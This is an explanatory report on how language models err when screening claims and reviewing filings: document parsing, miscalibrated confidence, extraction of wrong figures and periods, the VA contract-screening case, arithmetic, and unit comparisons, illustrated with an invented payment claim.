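# Language Models in Fraud Screening and Regulatory Review: Errors with Numbers, Dates and Misleading Text

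## What document review asks of a language model

Fraud screening and regulatory review are two kinds of document review. In fraud screening, an agency, insurer or bank ranks claims, invoices or filings by how much each deserves investigation. In regulatory review, an official decides whether a submission, such as a loan application or a request for approval, meets the rules. General-purpose language models, which are trained for broad use and not built or tested for one review task, now do some of the reading.

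The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses the assistant Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection documents, Graham (2026) reported in September in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from a bank's lending policies and looks for exceptions, gaps and violations in its loan files. These tools appeal to organizations with more documents than their staff can read. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), insurers can have people read only as many claims documents as staff and budget allow, so their calculations omit the information in the rest.

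### The steps of a review

Fraud involves obtaining something of value "through willful misrepresentation", according to *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US audit office. Courts or other adjudicators decide whether an act was fraud. Improper payments are a wider category that covers any payment the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whatever anyone intended. A document can show that an amount is wrong but seldom shows why, so screening produces leads and leaves the question of intent to investigators. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) describes how officials in the US health programme for older people search billing data for odd patterns such as sudden spikes. Such data helped them suspend payments to 15 suppliers that had allegedly billed more than $4 billion for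 urinary catheters they never supplied.

Regulatory review and fraud screening involve much the same work, although review ends in a decision and screening in a ranking. The reviewer copies stated values, dates and names from the document into fixed fields, and calculates other facts, such as a sum of invoices or a number of days. The reviewer then compares figures with each other and with outside records, applies a rule to the result, and flags the document if something fails. Errors in each step carry into the next. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 77% of the time.

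A model can attempt all five steps in a single answer, or a system can divide them up. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides them up for confidentiality agreements. One of its rules allows a party at most ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. The language model answers only small factual questions about the clause, such as whether it covers oral disclosure and whether its deadline is ten days or less. An ordinary program then combines the answers into a verdict, and anyone who doubts the verdict can see which answer produced it.

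Nobody can directly observe whether a model applies a rule, and a correct verdict is weak evidence that it used the rule at all. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping the document fixed while deleting the rule, replacing it with one from another field, or negating its obligations. If the verdict stays the same under all three changes, it came from surface features of the case or from patterns learned in training.

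### How a model reads a file

Before a language model can read a PDF or a scan, software has to convert the page layouts and pixels into a form the model can take in. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, describes a system that makes an image of every page, extracts the page's text separately, and gives the model both. Other systems use a document parser, a program that writes out the text and tables, and the model may never receive the page itself.

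Errors made in converting a page to text become factual errors later. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of 1,250 on the page becoming 1,350 in the text. In November 2026 they tested 44 systems on 4,317 pages. The best parser scored 90.1 out of 100, and the best general model reading page images, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. The testers work for LlamaIndex, which makes the winning parser, so the ranking deserves some caution. The scores cover formatting, charts and forms as well as figures, and one critical error takes at least ten points off a page's score, so they don't measure the share of figures that were correct. An older scoring method gave 98.6 both to a faithful conversion and to one that contained an invented table of percentages, because most of the page was right.

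Models convert documents less accurately when the images are poor. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compared 58 models on the same pages, once as clean images and once in forms such as photographs and screen captures. Scores were 11.61 points lower on average for the second set. A fraud screen tested on clean PDFs will probably do worse on the photographed receipts that claimants send in.

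Software next splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of a word or number, so one amount of money can take several. A model's context window, which is how much it can take in at one time, is also measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model's own answer counts towards this limit. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* listed a window of 1 million tokens for three of the company's models and at least 200,000 for the others. It put 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages or more.

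That page count applies to sparse pages of plain text. According to the company's PDF guide, the text of a typical page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, not counting the page image, so 200,000 tokens hold about 67 to 133 pages. A contract with its annexes can easily be longer. Newer Claude models return an error when the material does not fit, while earlier ones cut it off without warning. The program that calls the model can also send it only the opening pages, as happened in a US screen of veterans' contracts in 2025.

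Retrieval is the usual solution when a file or rulebook is too long for the model's context window. The system divides the documents into passages, searches for those that best match the question, and gives the model only these. *CTRAG* (2026), a framework for compliance checking, uses retrieval so that answers rest on source documents and not only on what the model retained from training. But if the search misses an amendment that changed the price, the model answers from the original contract, and nothing in the answer shows that the amendment was missed.

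The model then writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software selects one, often the most likely, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. The model generates an amount in euros the same way it generates the words around it. Unless someone adds a check, nothing in this process compares the finished figure with the document.

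### Why a wrong figure looks like a right one

If document conversion changes 1,250 to 1,350, a model that copies 1,350 is copying its input faithfully, so the wrong figure gets a high probability and the sentence around it reads as smoothly as it would with the right one. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) makes this argument about invoice extraction: many errors begin in an unreadable scan or an ambiguous layout, where the model cannot detect them. The model also tends to supply a plausible value when asked to fill a field that the invoice lacks.

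In a test of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, confidence scores only partly separated correct invoice fields from wrong ones. Kumar examined 267 fields that the model had extracted, of which about 27% were wrong. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.705, the model's own statement of its confidence gave 0.692, and asking five times and counting agreement gave 0.744.

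Later models did no better in a test at the Singapore bank OCBC. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.54 and 0.74 for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and order forms. Repeated questioning again added little, because the models often gave the same wrong answer every time.

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, reports a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 got only 49.0% of 13,859 fields from shop receipts right, but its stated confidence separated correct fields from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.845, so the signal can be useful. Even so, if one correct and one wrong field are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly 15 times in 100. A reviewer also cannot tell beforehand whether the model at hand behaves like Claude Sonnet 5 or like the two models at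 OCBC. All four developers have since released newer models, so the exact values are dated.

The underlying reason still applies to newer releases. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes a model's stated confidence as more generated text, because the model learned in training how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. Cautious wording has the same weakness. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) rewrote a model's least confident answers in hedged language to help readers spot mistakes, and found that hedging every answer worked just as well.

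Evidence from outside the answer does better. Jin and colleagues raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.99 on the same documents by combining the legibility of the scan, the value's position on the page, format and arithmetic checks, and a second model's reading.

### Measuring the errors

Every test of a screen uses the same few measures, which a small table of counts is enough to define. In a made-up example, a screen reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 have a real problem.

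| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claim | 80 | 870 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems: 40 / 120, or 33%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the screen flags: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.47. It is high only when both are high.
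- The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the screen wrongly flags: 80 / 950, or 8.4%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are real problems before any screening: 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

The same 80 wrongly flagged claims make up 8.4% of the sound claims and 67% of the flags. A vendor who quotes only the first figure leaves out what share of the flags investigators receive will be false. The gap between the two figures widens as the base rate falls. Thomas notes that false positives can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them, while false negatives let improper payments through.

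Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when problems are rare. The screen in the table is right 910 times in 1,000, but a screen that flagged nothing would be right 950 times while missing every problem. Malik and colleagues found the same effect in real contracts, where calling every clause compliant gave 86.5% accuracy but found no violations. When they asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, for a verdict directly, its accuracy was only 75.8%, although it did find violations, with an F1 of 0.42. Their divided system, which used the same model for the factual questions, reached 93.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.74.

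The gain is large, but it was measured on five contracts and one company's policies, and part of it may be due to the model's age. On a smaller set of policies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.65 working from the raw policy text, compared with 0.71 for the divided system running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Authors who gain from a mistake

Someone who asks a model to summarise a report normally wants the summary to be right, because any error hurts them. Most people who submit claims and filings are honest and make ordinary mistakes, but some gain money or an approval if the reviewer errs. They control the wording, the layout, the quality of the scan and what to leave out. They can state falsehoods as fact or plant text that works as an instruction to the model reading it. Those who submit frequently also learn which files get through.

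People use language models to write misleading documents as well as to review them. In August 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reported a US appeals board's finding to that effect. In *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026), the chief strategy officer of the US Social Security Administration's inspector general said that the government looks to AI to fight fraud and "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud".

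Published tests mostly leave out documents written to deceive. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found that adversarial testing, in which someone actively tries to defeat the system, was usually absent. None of the 18 reported whether its model's confidence matched how often the model was right. Gabani coded the sources alone, and the review covered only public literature, so firms may have better unpublished evidence. Still, a system tested only on honest documents will probably do worse in use, where some documents are deceptive.

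### An invented claim

The following file and its rules are invented. A supplier asks a public authority for final payment under a contract for goods, and the reviewer has to decide whether to pay, refuse or ask for more information.

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Contract | Signed on 14 March 2023 |
| Table of amounts, headed "€ thousand" | Contract value: 1,200. Amendment dated 05/06/2024: 150. Invoices: 480, 510 and 422 |
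| Acceptance record | The authority accepted the goods on 31 August 2024 |
| Claim for final payment | The supplier filed it on 3 March 2025 |
| Cover letter | The supplier states a total of €1.35 million and writes that an auditor confirmed it |
| Rule on claims | Claims are due within six months of acceptance |
| Rule of 1 January 2025 | Allows nine months, but only for contracts signed from that day |

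## Extracting the right figure from a long document

Extraction, or copying stated facts into fixed fields, can go wrong because a long file usually contains many numbers that a model could mistake for the one the reviewer wants. The file may list both an original and an amended price, this year's and last year's sales, or a parent company's and a subsidiary's debt. A model can also copy the right digits but miss the heading that gives their scale, misread a table whose columns have shifted, or never receive the relevant page. Sometimes it fills in a value that the document does not state.

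### The veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, had just joined the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group. On his second day he finished the first version of a program to screen the contracts, using AI to help write the code. The investigative newsroom ProPublica published an article examining the program in June 2025. A source had given its reporters the code and some of the results on a memory card, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025).

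The program called a language model twice for each contract, first to extract the contract number, the "total contract value" and other details, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. It put the value of around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

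Some contracts contained several dollar amounts, and the model returned the wrong one. ProPublica found that in other cases the model returned a number unrelated to the price, or the program gave it an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount. The correct values were in public databases such as USASpending, which lists federal spending.

Picking an irrelevant number from a page is a model error. Lavingia was using an older OpenAI model, which he said was the one the VA already had a contract for, and a newer one would probably make this mistake less often. But a better model would not have fixed the faults in the design. The system cut documents off at 10,000 characters, so the model never received any values that came later. It also used outdated versions and read documents for facts that a database already held. Nothing in the design caught the resulting errors,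 though a simple count of repeated values would have shown that around 1,100 unrelated contracts had exactly the same value.

The instructions had faults too. The extraction prompt included the criteria for cancelling contracts, which the model didn't need in order to copy a number. The second prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" but said little about what such care depends on, so the model flagged internet services for VA offices. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and then called it munchable, on the grounds that nothing showed a link to patient care. That contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. "Not found" may well have been correct for the text the model had, but an empty record should not have gone on to a decision.

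The harm these errors did is harder to establish. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The VA may have had other reasons for cancelling them. The inflated values may not have caused the flags either, since nearly every justification the model gave mentioned patient care. Lavingia acknowledged the wrong values but said that VA staff later corrected them and that no contract ended without human review. He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

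### The right line and the wrong number

Unlike the VA case, *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) breaks down errors by type. It covers ten small open models, which an organization can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. The test had 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages, and the model had to return the value, its scale, the page number and an exact quotation containing the number, or answer "not found". A program then checked that the model had received the page it cited, that the quotation was on that page and that the value was in the quotation.

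The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with evidence that passed these checks, and the worst answered 17.1%. Across all ten models, 944 answers passed every check and were still wrong. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% used a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line, and only 13% concerned the wrong item.

In a Bank of America filing, one table row reads as text "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", with brackets for negative numbers. Qwen3.5-9B was asked for the figure for the nine months to 30 September 2025, which is 3,145, but it answered −2,874, from another column. The answer passed because the page and the quotation were both right. The row doesn't show which period each number belongs to, because the periods are in the column headings. If the conversion to text also drops an empty cell, every later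 number in the row moves one column to the left, and a model that counts the columns correctly will still copy the wrong figure.

A scale heading such as "in millions" may appear only once above a long table, and a search that cuts the document into passages can separate it from the numbers. In Nandula's test, however, this explains few of the errors, because in most cases the models had the heading and still got the scale wrong. Only 30 answerable questions had no statement of units on the evidence page, and leaving them out lowered the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

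Accuracy across the ten models was 79.2% for current figures in the main financial statements but 41.4% for numbers in running text. Contracts and claims often state amounts in running text, so a screen tested mainly on tables may do worse on those documents. The largest of the ten models has 21 billion parameters, so the strongest language models probably make fewer errors than these ten did.

### Wrong periods and wrong companies

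Finding the right three pages is a large part of the work in a real file. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on much longer material, using 7,500 questions built from 2,472 filings that 43 US companies made between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions concern a detail in one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. The source text averages about 800 words for a single-passage question, 44,000 for a comparison and 36,000 for a multi-year question. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and four models trained for finance.

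Four of the models also answered a sample of the questions using passages found by a search. The scores below are the highest among those four.

| Type of question | Right passages supplied | Passages found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in one passage | 57.48% | 26.2% |
| Comparison of companies | 43–44% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 43–44% | 18.8% |

Most of the loss comes from the search, which can also leave part of a file unread. Jiang and colleagues reduced this loss by grouping the passages by company and year and then searching only the groups named in the question. The search's rate of finding the right companies rose from 13.2% to 52.9%, and its coverage of the right years rose from 94.6% to 98.7%.

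Wrong periods made up 5.03% of the errors in the multi-year questions, a higher share than in the other two question types. In one example, the model gave two correct revenue percentages, 70% and 65%, but attached each to the wrong year. Jiang and colleagues count unit errors and calculation errors separately. On questions spanning several documents, the finance models made fewer numerical errors, including these two types, than the general open models, but they invented facts more often.

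The 5% figure and Nandula's 30% measure different things. *Fin-RATE*'s questions require analysis, and 35.38% of the errors on its multi-year questions came from misunderstanding the question. Answers that are sound but incomplete also don't count as correct. In GPT-5's best run with retrieved passages on single-passage questions, 131 of 500 answers were correct and another 171 were partly correct. When the task is only to copy a figure, there are fewer other ways to fail, so getting the period right matters much more.

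In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models for 500 single figures and let them query a structured financial database. Claude Opus 4.5 got 90.8% right, and 29 of its 46 errors were figures for the wrong period. For example, the database labelled the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but the model requested 2023. Another nine errors came from choosing a similar series, such as gross production instead of net production. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company behind the database, and they blame most of the period errors on its undocumented labels.

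Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 build complete financial spreadsheets from company filings. The scoring rules give an automatic zero for using the wrong filing, the wrong period or a mixture of periods, because everything calculated from such data is useless. Experts who graded ten of the tasks found both models good at extracting information from the source documents, but the models sometimes linked projections to the wrong period and occasionally placed invented values among correct ones, where they were hard to spot. On the whole spreadsheet, not just the extraction, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% and Opus 4.6 61.8%, compared with 77.2% for human experts.

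Evidence on the models of late 2026 is less direct. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on professional workbooks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%. The tasks involve much more than copying figures, so these are not extraction rates. Still, the large gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that current models would beat the *Fin-RATE* scores, perhaps by a lot.

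### Values the document never states

*ExtractBench* (February 2026), a benchmark, distinguishes between a model omitting a value that the document states and supplying one where the document has none. A single accuracy score would combine these errors. A reviewer can see the gap left by an omission, but an invented value looks like any other value in the file.

In 125 of Nandula's questions, the figure was not on the pages provided. Each of the ten models correctly answered "not found" to between 77.6% and 100% of these. Across all ten, 73 invented answers still passed every automatic check, which can happen when a model gives a number that is on the page but answers a different question. Anyone choosing a model also needs to know its accuracy on answerable questions, because the one model that scored 100% here, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, got only 42.3% of those right and may answer "not found"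 too readily.

### A safer way to extract

Most of these errors call for changes to what the reviewer asks for and keeps. The first change is to define each field narrowly before the model reads the document. "Contract value" is ambiguous once a contract has been amended, so the field should specify, for example, "original contract value, before amendments". A field for a company's sales needs the company's exact name and the first and last day of the period, since "2023" can cover different periods in different records.

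Every field should also accept "not stated", because the model may invent a number if the form requires one. It helps to record which pages the model received, since "not stated" is evidence about the whole document only if the model received all of it. If the model received only the first 2,500 words of a long contract, someone has to read the rest. Either way, the program should stop before making a decision that depends on the missing fact. For tables, a second benchmark, *ExtractBench* (July 2026), instructs models to list every relevant row without merging any, and to use a short program for large regular tables.

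Each figure then needs a record of the page and the exact words or table cell it came from. Some commercial tools in the July benchmark already return the position of the words on the page. An ordinary program can confirm that the quotation exists, which catches many wrong answers with little effort. Most of the errors that passed Nandula's checks were on the correct line, so Nandula suggests also requiring the column heading and the statement of units, and checking that they belong to the figure.

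When an answer fails the check, asking the model again is risky. In Nandula's test, a retry raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it clearly increased that number. A model told that its value is not in the quotation can look for a line that contains the wrong value. Having the model reason at length before answering worked better. It reduced undetected errors for all five ranked models that could do it, and halved them for gpt-oss-20b, from 112 to 56 per 1,000 answers. However, it uses at least eight times as many tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B often hit its token limit, which lowered its accuracy to 74.6%.

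The model should record the number and its unit in separate fields, exactly as the document gives them. If it converts "1,200" under the heading "€ thousand" to 1,200,000, a reviewer can't tell a copying error from a conversion error. A program can convert the units later.

The last check is to compare the figure with an official record, such as a contract register or a payment ledger. If the record already holds the fact, as in the VA case, there may be no need to extract it. Records use their own labels and are updated with a delay, so the comparison must use the same period and the same version of the contract. If the figures don't match, reviewers should check both sources, since the register may not yet include an amendment.

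For the supplier's invented claim, the extracted record would look like this:

| Field | Number as written | Unit as written | Source location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract value | 1,200 | € thousand | Table of amounts, contract row and heading |
| Amendment | 150 | € thousand | Table of amounts, amendment row and heading |
| First invoice | 480 | € thousand | Table of amounts, invoice row and heading |
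| Second invoice | 510 | € thousand | Table of amounts, invoice row and heading |
| Third invoice | 422 | € thousand | Table of amounts, invoice row and heading |
| Total stated by the supplier | 1.35 | € million | Cover letter |
| Invoice dates | Not stated | – | Whole file searched |

Suppose the conversion to text loses the heading "€ thousand". The invoices become €480, €510 and €422, and their total becomes €1,412 instead of €1,412 thousand. All the digits match the page, so a check that only looks for "480" in the source will pass. A check that also requires a quotation for the unit will fail, and the claim will go to a person who can open the original page. The authority's contract register can also reveal the error. If it lists the contract at €1,200,000 and the extracted value is €1,200, the two differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, and a lost heading is a much more likely explanation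 than a change in the price.

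## Comparing quantities and calculating

Once the figures are in the record, the reviewer has to add up the invoices, compare the total with the contract's ceiling and perhaps work out a percentage. Language models make mistakes in these steps, even though they have won medals at international mathematics competitions. Models from 2025 often got long additions wrong, and current ones still choose the wrong formula or misread what they should calculate.

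### Adding without a calculator

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They tested 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

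Most of these errors are misalignments or close carry errors, which together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding, as if 510 were written one column too far to the left under 480. In a close carry error, it carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. For example, the tens column of 480 + 510 adds up to 9, so a wrong carry there gives 1,090 instead of 990.

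The carry errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of close carries. About one column in five is a close carry, so if p is 1%, the model would get a ten-digit sum right about 98% of the time and a 75-digit sum right about 86% of the time.

The way models produce answers helps explain the contrast with theorem proving. A model working on a proof can write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps and abandon the ones that fail, and a proof checker can reject a faulty result. A model that writes a total straight away produces it in a few tokens, starting with the leftmost digits. Because carries move from right to left, the model must choose the first digit before it has written any of the columns that could change it.

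Newer models that reason before answering do far better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models in October 2026 on sums and products of two numbers. The table shows how many answers six of them got exactly right when they wrote out their reasoning, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits (40) | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers (120) |
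|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 37 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 36 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 27 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 20 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 82 |

Amounts in a claim rarely have more than ten digits. At that length, Qwen3.5-27B was the only one of these six models to make mistakes in addition, getting two of 20 sums wrong. The weaker models mostly failed by running out of tokens, which a program can detect. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they gave complete answers that looked just like the correct ones.

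These results don't show how well a model adds up a column of 300 invoices, because every sum had only two numbers. A screen that reads many thousands of documents may also use a cheaper model or switch off reasoning to save money. Calculating percentages and taxes requires multiplication, where accuracy depends on which digits the numbers contain as well as how long they are. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits predicts accuracy well. This load is 25 for 412 × 21 and only 10 for 400 × 20, so a test on round amounts will probably overstate a model's accuracy.

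More testing can't guarantee that a model with a good record will always calculate correctly. Mohsenvand proved that when each step of a calculation can draw on the earlier steps, as in written-out reasoning, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem. Mohsenvand's own system avoids this problem by showing a small model only three cells of a worksheet at a time. The model can then meet only 2,446 different views, and it passed a test on every one. An ordinary program can add up invoices with the same certainty and much less effort.

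### How a model splits and represents numbers

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Groups of three can start from the left or the right of a number.

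| Method | 1412 | 141200 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 4 · 1 · 2 | 1 · 4 · 1 · 2 · 0 · 0 | Qwen3 |
| Threes from the left | 141 · 2 | 141 · 200 | GPT-5, Llama 3.1 |
| Threes from the right | 1 · 412 | 141 · 200 | Trinity Large |

When digits are grouped in threes from the left, a leading token 141 stands for 1,410 in a four-digit number and 141,000 in a six-digit number. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to Llama 3.1, notes that the model therefore needs the length of the whole number to identify the token containing the hundreds. When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always contains the hundreds, tens and units. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason its model groups digits from the right.

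Writing numbers with commas has a similar effect, because the commas force a split every three digits from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that this largely improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the gap between splitting from the left and from the right shrank in larger models. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) gives the reported gain for whole numbers as up to 20%.

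GPT-5's errors still reflected how it splits numbers into tokens. Bie and colleagues found it more accurate on numbers whose digits divide evenly into groups of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they were typically off by three places, while the Gemini models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, were off by one.

The best method is less clear. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic, but in Bie and colleagues' test, the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors. Commercial models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are probably the better guide to the effect of the tokens alone.

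However a number is split into tokens, the tokens don't contain its value. The model represents each token as a list of learned numbers, and nothing requires the lists for 153 and 154 to be similar. It learns magnitude from how numerals appear in text. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that found numbers laid out in models' internal activity along a line, on a logarithmic scale, digit by digit or along a helix.

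A model can contain the information needed to compare two numbers and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested comparisons between notations, such as 5.7 × 10² against a number in ordinary digits. A simple formula fitted to the models' internal activity identified the larger number fairly accurately, but the models' written answers were much less accurate.

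One explanation is that models calculate with many partial rules of thumb instead of one exact method. Nikankin and colleagues argued this in 2025 for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". For 480 + 510, one rule might favour results between 900 and 1,100, and another might favour results that end in 0. Together they make 990 more likely, but also 980 and 1,000. According to Bie and colleagues, that work mainly examined Llama models and answers that the model computes in a single pass, so it is weaker evidence about models that write out their steps.

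### Comparing amounts in different units

Sasaki and colleagues tested whether something similar happens when a model compares quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The numeral 110 is larger than 1.2, but the centimetre is the smaller unit, so the two clues point in opposite directions. If r is the numeral, u the unit and s(u) the unit's scale, the quantity margin is

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

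The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second if it is negative. With base-10 logarithms and metres as the base unit, the numerals contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, for a margin of about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A margin of 0.2 in either direction means the larger quantity is about 1.6 times the smaller.

Sasaki and colleagues tested five base versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and two small Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. They sorted 5,000 comparisons by margin. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and dropped sharply when it was near zero, most clearly within ±0.2. The pattern held for lengths and masses, in metric and imperial units, and comparisons that mixed the two systems tended to be harder. Errors were concentrated in comparisons where one quantity had the larger numeral, the other had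 the larger unit, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

A model that made small random errors in converting units would also do worse on close comparisons. To find out what the models relied on, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other, and fitted simple formulas that predict this preference from different cues. R² is the share of the variation in preference that a formula explains. These are the values for the smallest Qwen3 model on metric lengths:

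| Cues in the formula | R², all comparisons | R², margins within ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which numeral is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When two quantities are close, the correct measure explains almost none of the model's preference between them. Two crude facts, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explain about three quarters of it, though neither includes the size of the difference. This makes it unlikely that the model converts both quantities and then compares them.

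The formulas show only a correlation, so Sasaki and colleagues tested for causation by altering the model's internal activity. They located the parts that track the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. They replaced the first with activity from a second question and the other with activity from a third, then let the model finish. If these differences drive the answer, it should change to the one that the substituted values imply. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it did so 88% to 96% of the time in the layers reported, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replacing the two complete quantities worked less well.

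The two cues therefore have a causal effect, although Sasaki and colleagues don't claim to have identified the exact mechanism. They also looked at some answers from a small Qwen3 model that reasons in writing. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. Models that write out the conversion may largely avoid this weakness.

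In the invented claim, the invoices total €1,412 thousand and the cover letter gives €1.35 million. The numerals contribute log 1,412 − log 1.35, or about +3.02, and the units contribute 3 − 6 = −3. The two cues almost cancel out, leaving a margin of about 0.02, well inside the range where accuracy fell. The study covered only length and mass, short answers and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so applying it to money is an inference. Still, the precaution takes little effort, since a program can convert both amounts to euros and compare 1,412,000 with 1,350,000.

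### What the numeracy tests show

Three families of tests from 2024 and 2025 shaped the view that language models are bad with numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026), a survey, describes all three. Number Cookbook has 17 basic tasks, such as adding, comparing and rounding, on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. NumericBench covers six abilities and places the numbers in lists and running text. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in school word problems, and a companion test adds an irrelevant figure. Claim files contain many irrelevant figures, and in the companion test, adding one cut the scores of some models from 2024 by up to 65%.

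According to Ni's abstract, simple comparisons and additions of large numbers "routinely produce incorrect results across frontier models". The survey's own results are less severe than this suggests, since every model did better on reading and comparing numbers than on calculating, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on comparisons of very long decimals. The scores below are percentages, and "minimal" and "high" refer to how much Gemini 3 reasoned before answering.

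| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, shorter numbers | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
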